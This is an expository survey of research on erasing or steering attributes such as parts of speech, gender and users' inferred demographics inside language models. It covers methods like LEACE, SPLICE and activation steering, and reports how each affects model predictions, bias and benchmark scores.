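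## What happens when an attribute is erased inside a language model?

In most erasure experiments, researchers take vectors out of a model, edit them and train a new classifier on the result, which can adapt to whatever the edit changed. Even the tests of MANCE on 13 language models measured what classifiers could predict from vectors in a middle layer. Editing the vectors while a language model processes and generates text is a harder test, because the rest of the model cannot adapt to the edit.

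A large language model is a stack of several dozen layers. Each layer receives a vector for every token (a word or part of a word), adds something to it and passes it on. The final vector determines the probabilities of the next token. Training adjusts the layers to one another, so each works well only on the kind of vectors that earlier layers normally produce. A developer can refit the last layer of a small classifier in minutes, but Holstege and colleagues point out that refitting even the last layer of a language model usually takes more data and computing power than is available.

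Erasing an attribute at a single layer may also achieve little. Linear erasure can leave nonlinear traces of the attribute, and the later layers, which are nonlinear, can turn those traces back into a difference between the group averages.

### Erasing parts of speech from every layer

*Concept scrubbing*, which Belrose and colleagues introduced together with LEACE, therefore erases an attribute at every layer. Fitting each layer's edit separately on the original model might not work, because an edit at one layer changes the vectors in all the layers after it. Concept scrubbing fits the edits in order:

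1. Compute the vectors that enter the first layer for a large sample of text.
2. Fit LEACE to these vectors and apply it.
3. Run the edited vectors through the layer to get the input to the next one, and repeat until the last layer.

Belrose and colleagues tested this on parts of speech, which a program had labelled. They used about 4.2 million tokens to fit the edits and as many again to test them. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions at every layer. The table gives each model's prediction loss in bits per byte (a byte is roughly one letter of English), and lower is better. The last column gives the loss of a baseline that predicts tokens from how common they are, ignoring the context.

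| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
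| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

These are large losses. The smallest LLaMA model gives a typical stretch of seven letters a probability of about 1 in 28 at 0.69 bits per byte, and about 1 in 4,400 at 1.73. Deleting random directions hardly affected any model except the smallest, so the number of deleted directions can't explain the damage. Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded information about parts of speech.

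Some of the loss must still come from the method. SAL and LEACE both make parts of speech linearly unpredictable, but SAL did far more harm. Belrose and colleagues note that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate how much the models depend on part-of-speech information. LEACE probably exaggerates this dependence too. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than the baseline that ignores context. Missing information can't explain this, because a model that had adapted to losing all of its context could still predict from token frequencies. These models could not adapt, so their later layers made bad predictions from unfamiliar vectors.

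The random control shows that the part-of-speech directions matter much more than average ones, but it doesn't show how much of the damage is of this kind. Those directions may also carry other grammatical information, and deleting that would contribute to the loss.

*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) partly checks for such side effects. It used concept scrubbing to remove syntactic information from translation models, then tested whether the final encoder vectors still supported word-by-word translation of content words from English to Japanese, which requires no syntax. Performance fell only slightly. However, the test used a new linear classifier trained on the scrubbed vectors, so it shows that the vectors still contained information about word meaning, but not that the original model could still use it.

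We can't predict from these results how much erasing an author's gender or dialect would harm a model. Every word has a part of speech, and a model can hardly guess the next word without some idea of whether a noun or a verb should follow. Erasing an attribute with two groups also requires deleting only one direction per layer. The random control is mildly encouraging because it shows that large models can lose a few directions at every layer without much harm, as long as those directions carry little that the model needs. Whether a demographic direction meets that condition has to be tested. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts than parts of speech, judged by the models' behaviour.

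### Protecting a chosen task

LEACE changes the vectors as little as linear guardedness allows. SPLICE, the method of Holstege and colleagues, first protects a task that the developer has chosen. If Σxy holds the covariances between the vector and the task label, as Σxz does for the attribute, the projection P must satisfy

PΣxz = 0 and PΣxy = Σxy.

The first condition prevents a linear classifier from predicting the attribute from the vectors, and the second leaves the vectors' covariance with the task label unchanged. Among the projections that satisfy both, SPLICE uses the one that changes the vectors least. No such projection exists if the vectors covary with the task label in the same direction as with the attribute, because it would have to both remove and preserve that direction.

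The earlier example with two noisy numbers, x₁ for the attribute and x₂ for the task label, shows what the second condition does. With a correlation of r between attribute and task, linear erasure leaves only the score x₂ − r·x₁, whose covariance with the task label is 1 − r². SPLICE keeps the same score but enlarges it:

Px = (x₂ − r·x₁) / (1 − r²) · (r, 1).

At r = 0.9, this multiplies the score by more than five. The score's covariance with the task label returns to its original value, but the noise in the score grows by the same factor. A classifier that uses only the sign of the score makes the same predictions as before.

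Holstege and colleagues proved this for any two projections that delete the same directions. If the first projection gives two texts the same vector, their original vectors differ only in the deleted directions, so the second projection also gives them the same vector. The same holds in reverse, so an invertible linear map F converts the first projection's output into the second's. For any linear classifier with weights θ on the first output, the weights (F⁻¹)ᵀθ on the second give every text the same score. The same set of predictions is therefore possible from either output, and a classifier refitted on either one will make the same predictions if its loss has a single minimum.

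The theorem assumes that the refitted classifier has no regularization, the usual penalty on large weights. With a penalty, a classifier will use a feature less after erasure has shrunk it, because compensating would take a large weight. SPLICE should then have an advantage, since it restores the feature to its former strength. It should also help when nobody refits the classifier, as is usual with language models.

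To test the first prediction, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to distinguish professors from people in other occupations, then erased gender from its last layer. They varied the correlation between gender and occupation in the training data, from none to 90% of the men being professors and 90% of the women not. The test data never had this correlation. They repeated the experiment with toxic comments in English, German and French, erasing language instead of gender.

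In both experiments, SPLICE's lead over LEACE and SAL grew with the correlation, in overall accuracy and in the lowest accuracy for any combination of group and label. When the biographies were most skewed, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared covariance between the vectors and the professor label, and SAL kept 0.1%. As the theorem predicts, the differences in accuracy disappeared when the researchers weakened the regularization.

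SPLICE had no such advantage on the full set of biographies, with all 28 occupations. Without refitting, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 81.1% with both SPLICE and LEACE, and to 78.4% with SAL. After refitting, accuracy was about 81.5% with all three methods, the same as with no erasure. The gap between women and men narrowed by only one or two points. Holstege and colleagues suggest that gender and occupation are less strongly related in the full set than in their skewed samples.

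### Stereotypes, facts and the word "waitress"

The Llama experiments come closer to testing understanding, because the language model had to use the edited vectors as they were. Holstege and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "The plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of *he* and *she* as the next word. Each of the 320 occupations had two scores. The stereotype score is high for jobs that people associate with men, such as *plumber*, and low for jobs they associate with women, such as *nurse*. The factual score is high for *waiter* and low for *waitress*, because the word itself states the person's gender.

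The researchers wanted to erase the stereotype and keep the fact. They fitted each projection at the last layer on 219 of the occupations and tested it on the other 101. They then estimated how much a one-unit rise in each score multiplies the odds of *he* against *she*. An odds ratio of 1 means the score has no effect.

| Model and score | No erasure | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
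| Llama 2 7B, stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B, factual gender | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B, stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B, factual gender | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B, stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, factual gender | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed the stereotype and even reversed it slightly. SAL also removed most of the effect of factual gender. After SAL, Llama 3 8B was much less likely to continue a sentence about a waitress with *she*. This is a loss of comprehension, because a waitress is by definition a woman. LEACE did less damage than SAL to the two Llama 2 models, but it still cut the ratio in Llama 3 by more than half.

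Stereotype and fact probably overlap in these vectors because both concern gender and because the two scores are correlated across occupations. The researchers removed that correlation from the test prompts but chose the occupations for fitting at random. As in the two-number example, a method fitted to correlated data will delete part of what it should keep, so balancing the fitting data too might have saved some of the factual knowledge.

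SPLICE kept the most factual gender in Llama 3, though the factual ratio fell by nearly a third. In both Llama 2 models it raised the ratio by more than half, which is also a distortion, probably because of the enlargement in the formula above. SPLICE preserves the covariance between the vectors and the factual score, but the model's output also depends on the vectors in other ways, so the same covariance can produce a stronger effect. The side effects of editing several layers are evidently hard to predict. When the researchers edited the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B instead of one, the factual ratio rose to 78.17 with SPLICE and 26.12 with LEACE. When they edited the last five, SPLICE left the ratio almost unchanged at 15.09.

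The same distortion is visible in photographs. Holstege and colleagues erased smiles from pictures of faces while protecting information about glasses. On average, SPLICE darkened the glasses of people who were not smiling and lightened the area around the eyes of smiling people without glasses.

They also used WinoBias, a test of whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to. In one prompt, "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because he won the lottery", the model has to name the occupation of the person meant by *he*. Half the sentences fit gender stereotypes and half contradict them. The researchers erased information about whether a sentence fits the stereotype and protected information about the correct answer, which is one of 40 occupations. In two of the three Llama models, SPLICE raised accuracy more than the other methods, and the gain was particularly large on sentences that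 contradict the stereotype. Here, erasure improved the model's reading by removing a shortcut that leads to misreadings. But accuracy dropped as the researchers applied SPLICE to more layers.

These successes depend on knowing in advance what to protect. SPLICE preserved the factual gender of occupations because someone had scored each occupation for it. A language model has thousands of uses, and SPLICE doesn't specifically protect the ones that no label describes. The reported results also don't show how well the edited Llama models predict ordinary text, so damage elsewhere could have gone unnoticed.

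### Changing a chatbot's picture of its user

A chatbot mostly reads text by its user, so its vectors can reveal that user just as a sentiment classifier's vectors reveal the author of a tweet. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, found information about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B. They had few real conversations with labelled users, so they used language models to write conversations in which the user played a given role. After each conversation they added "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait, and trained a linear classifier on the last token's vector. The classifiers were right 94% to 98% of the time on new synthetic conversations. In a study with 19 volunteers, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after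 six turns.

To change a trait, Chen and colleagues added a fixed vector to the model's vectors at ten layers. For each trait, they generated pairs of answers to 30 questions, with the user set to opposite values, such as female and male. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the settings in 93% to 100% of cases. The model's answers therefore depend on these vectors, and the effect can go beyond tone. In one conversation, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

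That example suggests that making a chatbot insensitive to class could make it more accurate. Chen and colleagues did not test this, because their method sets a trait to a chosen value rather than erasing it. They also report no benchmark of accuracy or helpfulness for the steered model. Their volunteers wanted different things. Three got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male, and one woman was sad that the better setting didn't match her profile. But the chatbot had taken one man for a woman and recommended dresses to him, and he would have been happy with a stereotypical answer for men.

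Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tried to steer a chatbot towards making no assumptions about its user's identity. They wrote 14,000 conversations from templates for three models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, to control whether users stated their identity and whether they mentioned stereotypical foods, hobbies or character traits. Stereotypes alone had a strong effect. After a conversation about things associated with Asian people, a classifier applied to Gemma's vectors labelled the user Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. The models almost never gave this answer when users asked directly about their race, but it showed in their responses to indirect requests. For instance, Llama set a story about "my culture" at a festival with Korean street food and K-pop.

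Steering towards an identity that users had stated worked well. At the end of conversations full of stereotypes about another group, the models gave the stated identity the highest probability in at least 77% of cases. When users had stated nothing, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered towards "no information", which generally failed. Answers to indirect requests mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before steering. This may be because steering adds the same vector to every conversation, whatever is already there, while erasure subtracts the component that each conversation has.

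Strong steering can also ruin an answer. As the researchers increased the strength, mentions of the user's group took up more of the answer, until it was ill-formed and consisted only of the group's name. They chose a milder strength for each model, but their main results include no measure of accuracy or helpfulness, so it is unknown how much, if at all, the milder steering made answers worse.

Finding the right direction to erase is itself difficult. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained classifiers on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. With Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural conversations. The researchers labelled the natural conversations with the model's own estimates of the user, which they obtained through multiple-choice questions.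 A method that erases what explicit cues have in common could miss much of what a model infers from an ordinary chat.

Holmov and colleagues instead learned directions from natural conversations. They compressed the vector at the end of a conversation into 128 numbers and inserted these into a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. They trained both steps until the copy gave the same answers about the user as the original. Changing a trait through these numbers altered 78% of Llama's answers about it, compared with 21% through the uncompressed vectors and 13% with random changes of the same size.

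Edits aimed at one trait also flipped, on average, 37% of the answers about the 12 other traits. Some of this may be reasonable, because a model told that a user is a child should also lower its estimate of their education. Holmov and colleagues counted changed answers about the user, which does not show whether the model's other answers remained useful.

### What removal did to the answers

Two studies removed demographic directions and also measured general ability. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied hiring, where the trait belongs to the job candidate, not the user. They found that anti-bias instructions worked in simple tests but failed once the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black and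 female candidates.

For each layer, they used a separate set of synthetic texts to compute the difference between the two groups' average vectors, then rescaled it by how much each number in the vector varies. They moved every vector along this direction to the midpoint between the groups. This reduced the differences to below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network.

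The choice of the midpoint mattered. When Karvonen and Marks set the component along the direction to zero instead, some models performed much worse, and Gemma-3 could no longer produce valid answers. To see why, suppose the component averages 50 in one group and 52 in the other. Setting it to 51 for every text removes the average difference and changes a typical vector by about 1. Setting it to 0 also removes the difference, but takes away about 50 that all texts share and that the later layers may need. A frozen language model can't adjust to this shift, as a new classifier trained on the changed vectors easily could.

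With the midpoint, scores on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in many subjects, fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3. In settings that had shown no bias before, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%. Erasure therefore reduced these models' general ability only a little, although neither measure tests whether they still chose the better-qualified candidates.

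Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, applied removal to the demographics of a model's users. They had GPT-4o write matched conversations that differed only in whether the user hinted at their race, gender or age, for example by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration or using the slang phrase "no cap". Each conversation ended with a request for five films. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models they tested, while hints that the user was white changed none.

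They averaged the difference between the vectors with and without hints, and removed this direction v from three of the models while they answered:

h′ = h − α(v·h)v.

At α = 1, this is an ordinary projection. The researchers went up to α = 5, which reverses the component along v and makes it four times as large. The conversations in this test combined hints about two attributes to show whether removing one affected the other. The researchers measured the share of recommended films that GPT-4o associated with a demographic group.

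Removing an attribute significantly lowered the share of films associated with it in only 7 of 18 settings, even though the researchers picked the most effective removal strength for each. In three of those seven, the other attribute's share did not change. The best result was in Mistral, where removing gender lowered the share of gender-associated films by 17 percentage points and left the share of race-associated films almost unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, removing race lowered the share of race-associated films by 13 points but also lowered the share of age-associated films by 10. Removal still worked better than asking the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes made its answers more stereotypical.

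MMLU scores stayed within 0.6 points of the original at α = 1 and fell by at most 2.8 points at α = 5. The answers depended less on the trait in some settings, but Yan and colleagues did not train an attacker on the edited vectors, so the hints may have remained in them without affecting the films.

MMLU also does not test what this kind of removal is most likely to damage. Its questions come without a conversation, so a model could answer them all correctly and still miss what a user had said about themselves. The direction that Yan and colleagues removed is the difference between conversations with and without hints, and they acknowledge that it includes the topics of the hints as well as any demographic inference. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa may just want a film that suits the holiday. Yan and colleagues also warn that removing the age direction could stop a chatbot from choosing suitable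 films for a child. They did not measure how often the chatbot lost either kind of useful adaptation.
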